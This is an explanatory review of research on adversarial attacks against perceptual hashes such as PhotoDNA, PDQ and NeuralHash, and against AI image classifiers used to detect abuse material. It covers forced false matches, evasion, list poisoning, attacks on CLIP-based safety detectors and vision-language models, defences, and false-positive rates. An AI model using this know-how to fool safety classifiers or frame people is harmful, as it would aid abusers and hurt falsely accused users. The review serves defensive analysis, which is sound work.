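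Prokos and colleagues achieved their perfect score on PDQ with a very loose match threshold. They compared 157 unaltered, different-looking pictures and found that the closest two PDQ hashes differed in 92 bits, so they counted any distance below 90 as a match. One successful attack reduced the distance from 112 bits to 88, still far above Meta's recommended threshold of 31.

Longer attacks brought the PDQ distance down to zero but added a lot of visible noise. One picture started 120 bits from its target, and its quality had dropped sharply by the time it was 38 bits away. Prokos and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker can force a PDQ match at any threshold, but they did not show that the altered picture would still look untouched at the recommended threshold.

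Attacks on PhotoDNA produced fewer false matches than attacks on PDQ, but the altered pictures looked cleaner. One picture's distance from its target fell from 6,162 to 342 with only slight visible damage. Prokos and colleagues counted distances below 1,800 as matches, again because no two of their unaltered test pictures were closer than that. The distance formula and threshold that platforms use are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 17 matches would count in practice. The researchers judged PDQ somewhat more resistant than PhotoDNA overall.

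Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, objected that earlier black-box studies had given the attacker too much freedom. None of the six attack methods they tried on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash forced a match under strict limits on the number of hashes computed, the visible change and the remaining distance from the target hash.

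| | Prokos and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs tested | 30 pairs | 100 |
| Hashes computed per attack | about 2 million (PhotoDNA), 600,000 (PDQ) | up to 5,000 |
| PDQ bits that could still differ | fewer than 90 of 256 | at most 25 of 256 |
| Change to the picture, on Madden's scale | 0.19 (PhotoDNA), 0.42 (PDQ) | less than 0.1 |
| Forced PhotoDNA matches | 17 of 30 | 0 |
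| Forced PDQ matches | 30 of 30 | 0 |

Madden and colleagues set a more realistic match threshold for PDQ, slightly stricter than Meta's recommendation. Their limit on the number of hashes is harder to defend, because real attackers with the public PDQ code or the leaked PhotoDNA program can compute as many as they like. They also acknowledged that slow software had restricted how many they could compute. Their result shows that 5,000 hashes were not enough for the six methods they tried. It leaves open what an attacker could do with millions under the same limits on distance and visible change.

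They suggested that black-box attacks struggle because some hash bits flip irregularly after slight changes to a picture, which makes the attacker's estimates unreliable. As a defence, they proposed deliberately flipping some bits at random, and in their main test they flipped 10% of them. For PDQ, that is about 26 bits, which would use up most of Meta's threshold of 31 and leave little room for the changes caused by ordinary compression or resizing.

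An attacker without a copy of the hash function would be much weaker than the attacker either team assumed. This person could learn only from how a platform reacts to uploads, such as by closing an account, while the attack by Prokos and colleagues requires repeated measurements of the distance to the target. Prokos and colleagues note that Microsoft's terms for its online PhotoDNA service strictly limit customers' access even to scan results.

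Similar methods can also help abusive images escape a match, although Madden and colleagues concluded that, under realistic black-box limits on the attacker, hashes resisted such evasion better than earlier studies had suggested.

### White-box attacks on PhotoDNA

Madden and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their study because companies keep the details of their hash functions secret. That reason became much weaker for PhotoDNA in March 2026, when *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first published mathematical description of a function that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA for a large database of test images.

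The description shows that PhotoDNA is piecewise linear, so within each piece an attacker can calculate how the pixels affect the hash, much as with a linear classifier. Deryck and colleagues used this to attack a large and varied set of images. They forced both exact and near matches in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop, with success rates at or close to 100%. The earlier attacks had taken hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches.

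The researchers described the altered pictures as "visually appealing" and said that quality improved further if the hashes only had to be close. Near matches are more relevant because platforms accept close hashes. However, the description is the researchers' own judgement and does not establish how often an ordinary viewer would notice something wrong.

Deryck and colleagues tested the attacks on PhotoDNA itself as well as on their reconstruction. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a live CSAM detector. It shows that the deployed hash function has the weakness, though the researchers did not force a match with a real list on a platform.

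*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA* concludes that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them a picture with a hash close to that of illegal content. The experiments support only the claim that such a picture can be made. The sender would also need to know a listed hash, and human review could expose the false match before anyone acted on it.

The results have nevertheless entered the debate about European law. As of December 2026, 594 researchers from 34 countries had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), against indiscriminate scanning of private messages. It states that weaknesses in perceptual hashes allow targeted attacks that could produce false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users. Preneel is one of the letter's press contacts and Leblanc-Albarel signed it, so its claims about PhotoDNA are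 not independent of their research. No experiment has tested an attack near that scale, and the number of accusations would depend on how platforms handle matches.

One possible defence is a longer hash. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on ways to establish where images and videos come from, suggests lengthening the hash by dividing pictures more finely, which would take more computing and storage. The laboratory results give reason to doubt that length alone would help much. PhotoDNA's hash is more than four times as long as PDQ's, yet Prokos and colleagues could force a match with less visible damage to the image. The report also recommends having a person verify matches, which would catch a forced match regardless of the hash's length.

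An attacker could also alter the picture that goes on the list. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) treats this as the same attack in reverse, in which a harmful image is given the hash of a harmless one. If the altered image reached the list, every unaltered copy of the harmless picture would match it, and examining those copies for traces of editing would reveal nothing. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer designed their experiments with this kind of poisoning in mind.

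### Classifiers

A classifier is easier to attack than a hash matcher in one respect, because the attacker does not need to know a listed hash. But outsiders have no public or leaked CSAM classifier to study and cannot lawfully collect the images needed to build a realistic copy, so researchers have tested public classifiers for nudity and other unsafe content instead.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) compared how well several image classifiers handled altered pictures. For each classifier, the researchers drew three random samples of 500 pictures that it had classified correctly, altered them, and counted how many it still got right. NudeNet, a public nudity detector, did worst, at only about 29% to 30%. Classifiers built on large models that process both images and text did best. The researchers linked the difference partly to training, since NudeNet is a fairly small network trained on 160,000 labelled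 images, while the more robust classifiers started from much larger models. The classifiers were also easier to fool with altered AI-generated pictures than with altered photographs.

NudeNet's low score combines different kinds of mistake, so it does not show how often an edit made a harmless picture look unsafe. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) measured only the opposite error, unsafe pictures passing as safe, in a detector that the organisation LAION uses to label unsafe pictures in its public image collections. The detector's accuracy on unsafe pictures fell to 0% when the attacker knew its inner workings. This result makes it plausible that small edits could also make a detector flag harmless pictures, but a classifier is not necessarily equally easy to fool in both directions.

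LAION's detector relies on CLIP, a widely used model that relates images to text. In what they described as a proof of concept, the same researchers built another detector on a version of CLIP trained to resist altered pictures. It recognised unsafe pictures well and strongly resisted attack, but it wrongly flagged more safe ones. On a platform, protection against deliberate edits could therefore increase the number of accidental false alarms.

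Results from NudeNet or LAION's detector do not show how Google's classifier, or any other secret CSAM classifier, would respond. An attacker without access to the classifier would have to prepare a picture on a public stand-in and hope that it also fooled the real one. Researchers call this effect transfer. In Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's hash experiments, transfer worked well between similar networks and poorly between unlike designs. Transfer to CSAM classifiers, whose designs are not public, remains unproven.

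### Other AI systems that read images

Recent experiments on other systems better show how unpredictable transfer can be. *DecisionRobust* (October 2026) tested AI models that choose an answer to a question about a picture. The researchers altered each of 160 pictures by at most 8 levels out of 255 per colour value, a common limit for changes meant to be hard to see. They prepared the edits on three models and tried them on ten others.

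The edits changed some of the other models' answers, but unevenly. OneJev-4B was the most susceptible model overall, but two others did worse on questions about web pages. On geometry problems, the edits fooled none of the four models that the researchers examined most closely. Preparing an edit on three models at once therefore did not guarantee that it would work on a fourth, and a model's overall score did not reliably predict how it would do on a particular kind of picture.

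Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar weakness. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reports that simple detectors can distinguish real photographs from synthetic ones almost perfectly under normal conditions, but are highly susceptible to small, deliberate changes to the images. To address this, the researchers trained a detector on both altered and unaltered images.

Medical software can also misread scans that look unchanged. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), researchers attacked a program that looks for a target in CT scans, which are cross-sectional images made from X-ray measurements. Hospitals can use such programs instead of human readers to compare scanner settings. The attacker knew the program's inner workings. The program identified the target correctly in an original scan but misclassified the scan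 after a change that the researchers described as visually imperceptible. With larger changes, the program also placed the target in the wrong part of the scan.

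## Tests of whether people or software can spot the edits

Researchers who attack detectors usually judge visibility with a formula or by eye, so they rarely test with viewers whether their edits are "imperceptible". Studies of people viewing similar edits to ordinary photographs suggest that they can usually still tell what the picture shows, whether or not they notice the edit. Software built to find the edits has a poorer record, mainly because an attacker who knows the method can often work around it.

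### Why a pixel limit is only a proxy for visibility

Most researchers limit an edit by setting ε, the largest change allowed to any colour value. This simplifies calculation, but it treats every part of the picture alike. Faint noise that disappears in gravel or leaves may stand out in a clear sky. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) informally observed that changes of the same size can also look larger in dark areas.

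An edit's pattern also affects how visible it is. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) compared edits with their mirror images. Both had the same ε, but the original edits distorted the pictures more visibly.

Viewing conditions also affect whether people notice an edit. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, a picture 15.24 cm wide stood 61 cm from the viewer and filled about 14 degrees of the visual field. On a phone held at 40 cm, the same picture might be 4 cm wide and fill less than 6 degrees, so each detail of the edit would look about 2.5 times smaller. Zooming in would make the details larger again. The eye sees fine detail only in roughly the central 5 degrees, so someone who glances at a large picture may miss an edit near its border.

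Similarity formulas such as SSIM account for more of this than ε does, but researchers still have to decide which score counts as invisible. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to protect them from attack and called the changes imperceptible. The average SSIM was 0.987 for one hash function, and an example picture looked nearly unchanged. For another hash function the average was 0.70, and the researchers acknowledged visible differences in texture.

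### Experiments on human viewers

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether edits designed to fool neural networks could also mislead people. They designed the edits against ten networks at once, with ε = 32, which was large enough for people to notice. Each of 38 participants saw photographs for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a noise pattern, and had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, they turned some edits upside down before adding them, so that the amount of distortion stayed the same but the edit no longer lined up with the picture.

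Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on edited photographs than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues, an overlapping team who appear to report the same experiment, estimated that the edits raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the controls. Without a time limit, people could generally still identify the edited photographs correctly.

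Veerabadran and colleagues then tried smaller edits, from 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, almost 400 participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side. In one experiment, the researchers might show two versions of a picture of an omelette and ask which looked more like a cat. At 2 levels, participants chose the version edited towards that category 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to prepare the edits made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time. Across all edit sizes, the participants' bias in that experiment was about 5 to 7 percentage points.

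The researchers asked about resemblance, not tampering, and a forced choice can be influenced by something the participant never consciously notices, so the 52% figure does not mean that people saw the edit. Nor does it mean that they mistook omelettes for cats, since participants made relatively few errors when identifying single pictures, even at 16 levels. In a separate test at 32 levels, 50 people sorted cats and dogs without a time limit and got 13.5% of the edited pictures wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accepted that edits this large may simply have hidden useful details.

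Other psychologists disagree about how far people and machines respond to the same features. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to a misleading image, even one resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement between people and machines, which fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Many of the images tested were synthetic patterns or had obvious changes, so the dispute has little bearing on faint edits to photographs.

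### What a moderator has to see

A moderator who opens a flagged picture only needs to decide whether it is harmless, not whether someone has edited it. If the picture shows a dog, the moderator can reject the flag without noticing any edit. The coloured patches that Struppek and colleagues sometimes left in their altered pictures would not change that decision.

The experiments on viewers support this, since people with enough time mostly identified the edited pictures correctly. However, the participants were sorting pictures of animals and everyday objects, not reviewing suspected abuse images. It is harder to judge whether a family photograph of a child in the bath is harmless, with or without an edit. Review also fails if nobody opens the file or the reviewer makes a mistake, as happened in some of the cases in a later section.

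Whether someone has edited a picture matters to investigators who want to know why a false match occurred and to people who approve entries for a hash list. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, pointed out that an altered image could look as if it belonged on a list while its hash matched unrelated scenes. A reviewer who checked only what the image showed would approve it.

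Software that recognised edits could still save moderators work. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, cited a figure of 15,000 moderators at Facebook alone, and many forced matches would add to their queue. But if a platform automatically dismissed every flagged picture that seemed edited, a false alarm from the edit detector could let a real abuse image through. It would be safer to use the result only to decide which pictures moderators review first.

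### Statistical detectors and Tramèr's argument

A statistical detector measures some property of a picture, or of a network's internal response to it, and rejects the picture if the result is unusual. This works only if edited pictures differ from ordinary ones in a way the attacker cannot remove. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten such methods and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to edited images. Many of the methods missed edits even when the attacker had not tried to evade them.

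Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to be suspicious of strong claims about detection. Consider a system that either names a picture's category or rejects the picture. It is robust on a picture x up to size ε if it names x correctly and, for every edited version within distance ε, either rejects it or still names it correctly. Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects a picture and withstands edits half as large:

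1. The classifier receives an edited picture x̂, at most ε/2 away from x, and runs the system on it. If the system names a category, the classifier gives that answer.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the system accepts, then gives that picture's category.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The answer is also correct. If the search finds a picture x′, then

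d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the system never gives a wrong category within distance ε of x. So a system that reliably handled edits of up to 16 levels by rejecting them would yield a classifier that was reliable up to 8 levels. Tramèr also proved a similar result in the other direction, from robust classifiers to robust detectors.

The search in step 2 would take far too long on a real neural network, so the theorem does not produce a usable classifier. It casts doubt on a detector only if robust classification would remain hard even with unlimited searching. Tramèr cited evidence, though not proof, that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data rather than computing power. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the inequality above, which excludes some ways of measuring sticker-like patches. The theorem concerns protection against every edit of a given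 size, so a detector may still catch careless attackers.

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. Most of their designers had tested only attacks prepared without regard to the detector. The results for one detector, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, against edits of up to 10 levels. That still looks implausible, because in April 2026 the best classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard reached only 73.71% on the same collection, against smaller edits of up to 8 levels.

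The theorem also applies to hash matchers, because they classify pictures as matches or non-matches. The theorem gives no reason to doubt human review. Tramèr treats human vision as evidence that robust classification is possible, and a moderator can classify a picture without first detecting an edit.

### Comparing several copies of an upload

Another kind of software makes a simplified copy of an upload, for example by recompressing it, and runs the detector on both versions. A large change in the output suggests an edit, because mild compression should preserve a photograph's main content but may disrupt a finely tuned edit. The "feature squeezing" method of Xu and colleagues, one of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, works this way. Its reported results implied that a classifier could reach 67% accuracy against edits half as large, but the best classifier Tramèr tested reached 54%.

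An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to make an edit that passes it. Checking only the original upload is also risky because *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes edited images that a detector classifies as ordinary until software rescales or recompresses them.

Instability does not prove that a hash match was forged. A heavily cropped copy of a real abuse image may lie just inside the match threshold, and recompression could push it out. A platform that dismissed all unstable matches would lose some genuine ones.

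Sun and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, DualShield, which adds random noise to both the upload and the listed image, compares their hashes, and repeats this many times. The majority result decides whether they match. A mathematical guarantee follows from how consistently the comparisons agree. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of comparisons would give the majority result, then no edit to the upload smaller than

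R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the decision. Edit size here means the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so R is zero when p is 50%, about σ when p is 84% and about 2σ when p is 97.7%. Because the system estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

DualShield also makes a small protective change to each reference image before publication. Sun and colleagues tested the system on eight neural hash functions against attackers who knew the hash function, the threshold and the defence. The attackers' average success rate at making a copy escape a match fell from 98.6% to 43.8% with the repeated comparisons and to 11.8% with both measures. The guaranteed radius averaged about 0.3, much smaller than the edits in the tests.

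This is one of the strongest recent results, but it would be hard to apply to CSAM. The protective change does not help with abuse images already circulating. The repeated comparisons require noisy versions of the listed image, and a platform normally holds only its hash. An organisation such as NCMEC could compute hashes of many noisy copies in advance, but this would make the list much longer.

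Sun and colleagues also did not study attacks that force false matches, which they left for future work. The formula applies to non-matches as well as matches, so repeated comparisons could in principle guarantee that a small enough edit would not cause a false match. The system would need that guarantee for every entry on the list.

Madden and colleagues propose random bit flips, which also rely on chance to frustrate an attacker. Tramèr warns that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

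### Training on altered pictures

In adversarial training, software searches for the small edit to a picture that most damages the network's answer, then adjusts the network to handle the edited picture correctly. In 2021, Tramèr called it the only defence of its type to have "stood the test of time". It reduces the problem but does not remove it. The leading RobustBench classifier was right about 93.68% of unaltered pictures but only 73.71% under attack, a loss of about 20 percentage points. Another entry scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks but 73.10% against a stronger one.

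In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to perceptual hashing. They trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ while keeping the hashes of different pictures apart. Their method calculates limits on how far any edit of a given size could move the hash, rather than only looking for one damaging edit.

They then tried to force false matches with full knowledge of the networks. On everyday photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the attack succeeded 89.75% of the time against an unprotected imitation of PhotoDNA, 21.73% after ordinary adversarial training and 18.69% with CertPHash. The edits were large, with changes of about 25 levels. The attacks ran for at most 100 steps, far fewer than Struppek and colleagues needed on average against NeuralHash, so a longer attack might succeed more often.

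In a test closer to content moderation, Yang and colleagues altered 6,000 celebrity portraits, trying to match each one to the closest hash from 6,000 sexually explicit images. The table shows how often they succeeded against networks trained to resist edits of 1 level or 8 levels.

| Largest change to a colour value | Forced matches, trained for 1 level | Forced matches, trained for 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
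| 4 levels | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 8 levels | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| 16 levels | 2.15% | 0.04% |
| 32 levels | 44.28% | 21.28% |

The results for small edits are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues gave no figures for an unprotected network in this test, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the training. They calculated their mathematical guarantee against false matches only for a small network that hashed handwritten digits, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. The guarantee held for 95.41% of cases at their PDQ threshold.

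Sun and colleagues later found a more basic problem when they tested CertPHash on other images. With their settings, its version of PDQ matched 100% of unrelated pairs, which would make it very hard to evade but useless for finding abuse images. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. If each comparison were independent, a harmless picture compared with 100 entries would have a 99.8% chance of at least one false match. Yang and colleagues had reported almost no false matches under most of their settings, but they had chosen the threshold that gave the best results. Anyone wanting to use such a hash would first have to find a threshold that worked with a list of millions of entries.

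### Adding a second hash or model

A platform can also check each match with a second detector that works differently. In August 2021, outsiders created an artificial image with the same NeuralHash as a photograph of a dog. In an early example of such a check, Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow ran both pictures through CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and compared its output with the 10,000 most common English words.

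CLIP ranked "dog" as the second-closest word to the photograph, after "lycos". The closest words to the artificial image included "generated", "computed" and "tile". CLIP therefore distinguished two pictures that NeuralHash could not tell apart. Dwyer suggested that Apple could use a similar model to check matches before sending them to human reviewers.

The check covered only one pair of pictures, and nobody had designed the artificial image to fool CLIP. CLIP associated that image with the word "generated", so an almost unchanged photograph would be a different test. The scores were close together, at 0.251 for "lycos", 0.248 for "dog" and 0.241 for the tenth word, "carlos", so it is not obvious where a platform should set a cut-off. Dwyer also proposed asking the model directly whether a picture was CSAM, but that would make the second check a classifier, which would make errors as other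 classifiers do.

Fooling two detectors is harder than fooling one because the same edit has to trigger both. Suppose two linear classifiers use weights of the same size a, with unrelated patterns of plus and minus signs. The signs agree on about half of the pixels, where one change raises both scores. On the rest, any change that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. If each of n pixels can change by at most ε, the best edit against one classifier raises its score by naε, but an edit that raises both equally can add only about naε/2 to each. The attacker can make up the difference by doubling ε. Fooling two hash functions could require a larger increase, because the edit would have to make many bits of both hashes match their targets.

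Adding a second detector helps less if both detectors respond to similar features. Elsayed and colleagues tested their edits on two networks they had not used to make the edits, one of which had undergone adversarial training, and fooled them between 57% and 89% of the time. Pairing a rule-based hash function with a neural one, as Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer suggested, should offer more protection. Keeping the second detector secret would also help, because the attacker could not check an edit against it in advance. An attacker who knows both detectors can target both with one edit, and the attack on LAION's detector showed that CLIP offers no special protection.

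Requiring two detectors to agree also makes a platform miss more abuse images. If each one catches 95% of altered copies of known images, and their misses are unrelated, both detectors will flag the same copy only about 90% of the time. A platform can avoid this loss by sending disagreements to a moderator instead of dismissing them, but then the second detector saves less review work.

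## Error rates on unaltered images

Detectors sometimes falsely match unrelated, unaltered pictures. For years, the best-known estimate for PhotoDNA has been one error in 50 billion, with no published test to support it. The estimate could mean errors per image or errors per comparison between two images. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published a test on about 200,000 photographs of faces. They found far more false matches than the estimate allows per image, but at the stricter of two thresholds, their result was close to the estimate per comparison. The difference matters because a platform compares every upload with a long list of hashes, so each image has many chances to match falsely.

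### How the researchers counted wrongful matches

The faces came from CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. For comparison, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the same number of pictures without people from PASS, another public collection. They also made four blurred copies of the portraits. Three were blurred all over, one lightly, one moderately and one heavily, and the fourth was blurred only on the face. They expected blurring to be common in CSAM because perpetrators want to hide their identity.

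They then hashed every picture and looked for matches within each set, so each picture served both as an upload and as an entry on the list. They counted a match as wrongful if the two pictures looked different to a person, disregarding minor differences such as brightness, a slight rotation, lower resolution, an added logo or a little noise. The researchers judged this by eye because no single formula covers all these changes. They treated doubtful cases as legitimate matches, so their counts of wrongful matches are, if anything, slightly low.

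CelebA contains at least 4,629 pictures that duplicate or closely resemble others. The hash function should match these to the pictures they resemble, so the researchers used them to measure false negatives. Setting them aside left 197,970 distinct portraits.

### NeuralHash on faces

For NeuralHash, the researchers counted only pairs in which all 96 bits agreed.

| Pictures | Wrongful matches | Pictures involved | Pictures hashed before the first wrongful match | Similar pictures missed |
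|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 0 | 0 | none found | not reported |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 24 | about 70,000 | 64.7% |
| Faces, lightly blurred | 12 | 25 | about 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | 12 | about 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Faces, moderately blurred | 126 | 260 | about 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Faces, heavily blurred | 270 | 588 | about 3,100 | 47.3% |

On faces, NeuralHash falls far short of the 280 trillion pictures expected of an ideal 96-bit hash, partly because some of its bits are lopsided. If a bit equals 1 in a share p of the pictures, two random pictures agree on it with probability

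p² + (1 − p)².

The chance that two randomly chosen images have the same value for a given hash bit is 50% if the bit is 1 in half of all images, and 68% if it is 1 in four fifths of them. If the bits are independent, multiplying these probabilities across all the bits gives the chance that the two images have the same hash.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked the 96 hash bits on 30,000 pictures from each set. For pictures without people, every bit equalled 1 in between 35% and 65% of the pictures. For unblurred faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces, 61 did. If this imbalance were the only cause of matches, the first match would still come only after about 12 trillion unblurred faces, or 18 billion heavily blurred ones.

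Most of the shortfall must therefore come from bits that vary together. Two independent bits that are each 0 or 1 equally often match about half the time. The share of bit pairs that matched less than 40% or more than 60% of the time was 0.22% for pictures without people, 14% for unblurred faces and 48% for heavily blurred faces. Portraits share a layout, with a face in the middle and shoulders below, so many of the bits probably record the same few facts about it. Heavy blurring removes much of what distinguishes one portrait from another.

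Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of ImageNet images with exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later described their work as the first to demonstrate such collisions. The later study added a count on faces and an explanation of why faces collide so early.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. Around the end of 2023, about a year after cancelling its scanning plan, it had also replaced the NeuralHash files on Macs without explanation. The researchers tested the new version, which again produced 12 wrongful matches on unblurred faces and none on pictures without people, but more than 1,000 on heavily blurred faces.

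### PhotoDNA at two thresholds

PhotoDNA's hash consists of 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Two different pictures almost never share all of them, so the test had to count near matches. Because the settings that platforms use are secret, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel relied on earlier outside research. They measured the distance between hashes as the square root of the summed squared differences and tried thresholds of 150 and 175.

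| | Threshold of 150 | Threshold of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful matches among unblurred faces | 1 | 32 |
| Pictures involved | 2 | 64 |
| Similar pictures missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |

The closest two different faces were 144 apart. PhotoDNA produced no wrongful matches on pictures without people.

The thresholds came from *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024), which found no false matches below a distance of 200. This is compatible with the result for the faces because Steinebach made only about 98 million comparisons, against 19.6 billion for the faces. He compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders with one another, and 600 pictures from a varied collection with the other 160,000 or so. Even if his pictures had collided as often as the faces did at a threshold of 175, he could have expected only 0.16 false matches. Steinebach called his experiments minimal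 compared with practical use and warned that platforms checking billions of images might need a lower threshold.

The studies are harder to reconcile on false negatives. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA recognised about 98.7% of recompressed copies at a threshold of 150 and 99.55% at 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that it missed up to a quarter of similar pictures, but not all of these were copies. Some were separate photographs of the same person in a very similar pose, which a tool for finding copies of known images does not have to match.

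Cropping may account for some of the other misses, since Steinebach found that it reduces PhotoDNA's ability to recognise pictures. The share of circulating copies that PhotoDNA misses therefore depends on how people have edited them, which the CelebA figures don't measure.

The researchers also informed Microsoft of their findings and described the discussions that followed as constructive.

### Effective hash length

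To estimate what would happen with more pictures, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated each function's effective hash length, which is the number of independent, evenly distributed bits that would give the collision rate observed. If that number is n′, two random pictures match with probability 1/2^n′. In a set of N pictures, the expected number that match at least one other picture is

q = N(1 − (1 − 1/2^n′)^(N−1)).

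When matches are rare, an ideal hash of n′ bits produces about N²/2^n′ false matches (q) among N portraits. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, N is 197,970 and q is 2, so 2^n′ is about 19.6 billion and n′ is 34.2. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash therefore produced as many false matches on these portraits as an ideal hash of about 34 bits would.

| | Effective length | Estimated share of pictures with a false match in a set of 100 million |
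|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold of 150 | 34.2 bits | 0.51% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold of 175 | 29.2 bits | 16.1% |
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 30.7 bits | 5.46% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 26.0 bits | 77.51% |

The 16.1% figure appears slightly too high, since the equation gives about 15% for 29.2 bits. The estimate for a threshold of 150 is much less certain because it rests on a single match. A 95% confidence interval for that match rate gives an effective length of roughly 32 to 39 bits and a share between about 0.01% and 3%.

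Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked the method against their own data. Its predictions were close to the number of matches they found for NeuralHash on moderately and heavily blurred faces, and for PhotoDNA at thresholds of 175 and 220. This supports the formula for sets of up to about 200,000 portraits. The extrapolation is to a set about 500 times larger, and it assumes that the additional pictures would resemble one another as much as the first ones did.

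The percentages in the table also describe an unusual kind of search, in which someone compares 100 million pictures with one another. The share of pictures with a false match grows with the set because each new picture is also a new target. A platform compares uploads with a separate list, so the risk for each upload depends on the length of the list and not on the number of uploads. If the list has L entries, that risk is approximately

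L/2^n′,

as long as the result is small. With 12.1 million entries, the length of NCMEC's shared list, an effective length of 34.2 bits would give a false match for about one upload in 1,600. At 29.2 bits, it would be about one in 50. These figures would apply only if uploads and listed images resembled one another as closely as CelebA's portraits do.

### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The figure of one in 50 billion predates any public test of PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, set in 2008. The technology had to misclassify an image as child pornography no more than once in 50 billion and recognise at least 99% of the images it was meant to find.

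Farid discussed similar criteria in an interview for SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021). He agreed that they had been "set up to fail" and said that any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time, "and even today". He added that the technology companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he may not have meant that PhotoDNA failed the criteria.

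In his written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) gave PhotoDNA "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". He did not explain where the rate came from, and it is the same number as the requirement, so it may have begun as a design target or a calculation rather than a measurement.

Later documents present the rate more firmly. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) describes it as an estimate based on testing, but cites only Farid's testimony for it. The Commission had made the same statement in 2023, and EDRi (2024), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it was unverified.

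Steinebach mentions an even lower figure, from an NCMEC study that reportedly put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate below 1 in 1 trillion. He suspects the figure mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

### Errors per comparison and errors per image

A false-positive rate can be the number of errors per comparison between two hashes or per image checked. Checking one image against a list of a million hashes takes a million comparisons, so the per-image rate can be a million times higher than the per-comparison rate.

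If the claim refers to comparisons, the test on faces comes close to it at a threshold of 150. The number of different pairs among 197,970 portraits is

197,970 × 197,969 / 2 ≈ 19.6 billion.

One of those pairs matched wrongly, a rate about two and a half times the claimed 1 in 50 billion. If the claim were exactly right, a test of this size would produce 0.39 false matches on average, and at least one about a third of the time. With only one false match, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 770 billion, so the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, which is only roughly true because each portrait belongs to many pairs.

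At a threshold of 175, the test produced 32 false matches, or one in about 612 million comparisons. The claimed rate would have produced fewer than one, so the result contradicts the claim for these pictures. An error rate for PhotoDNA is incomplete without the threshold, since changing it changed the result 32-fold in this experiment.

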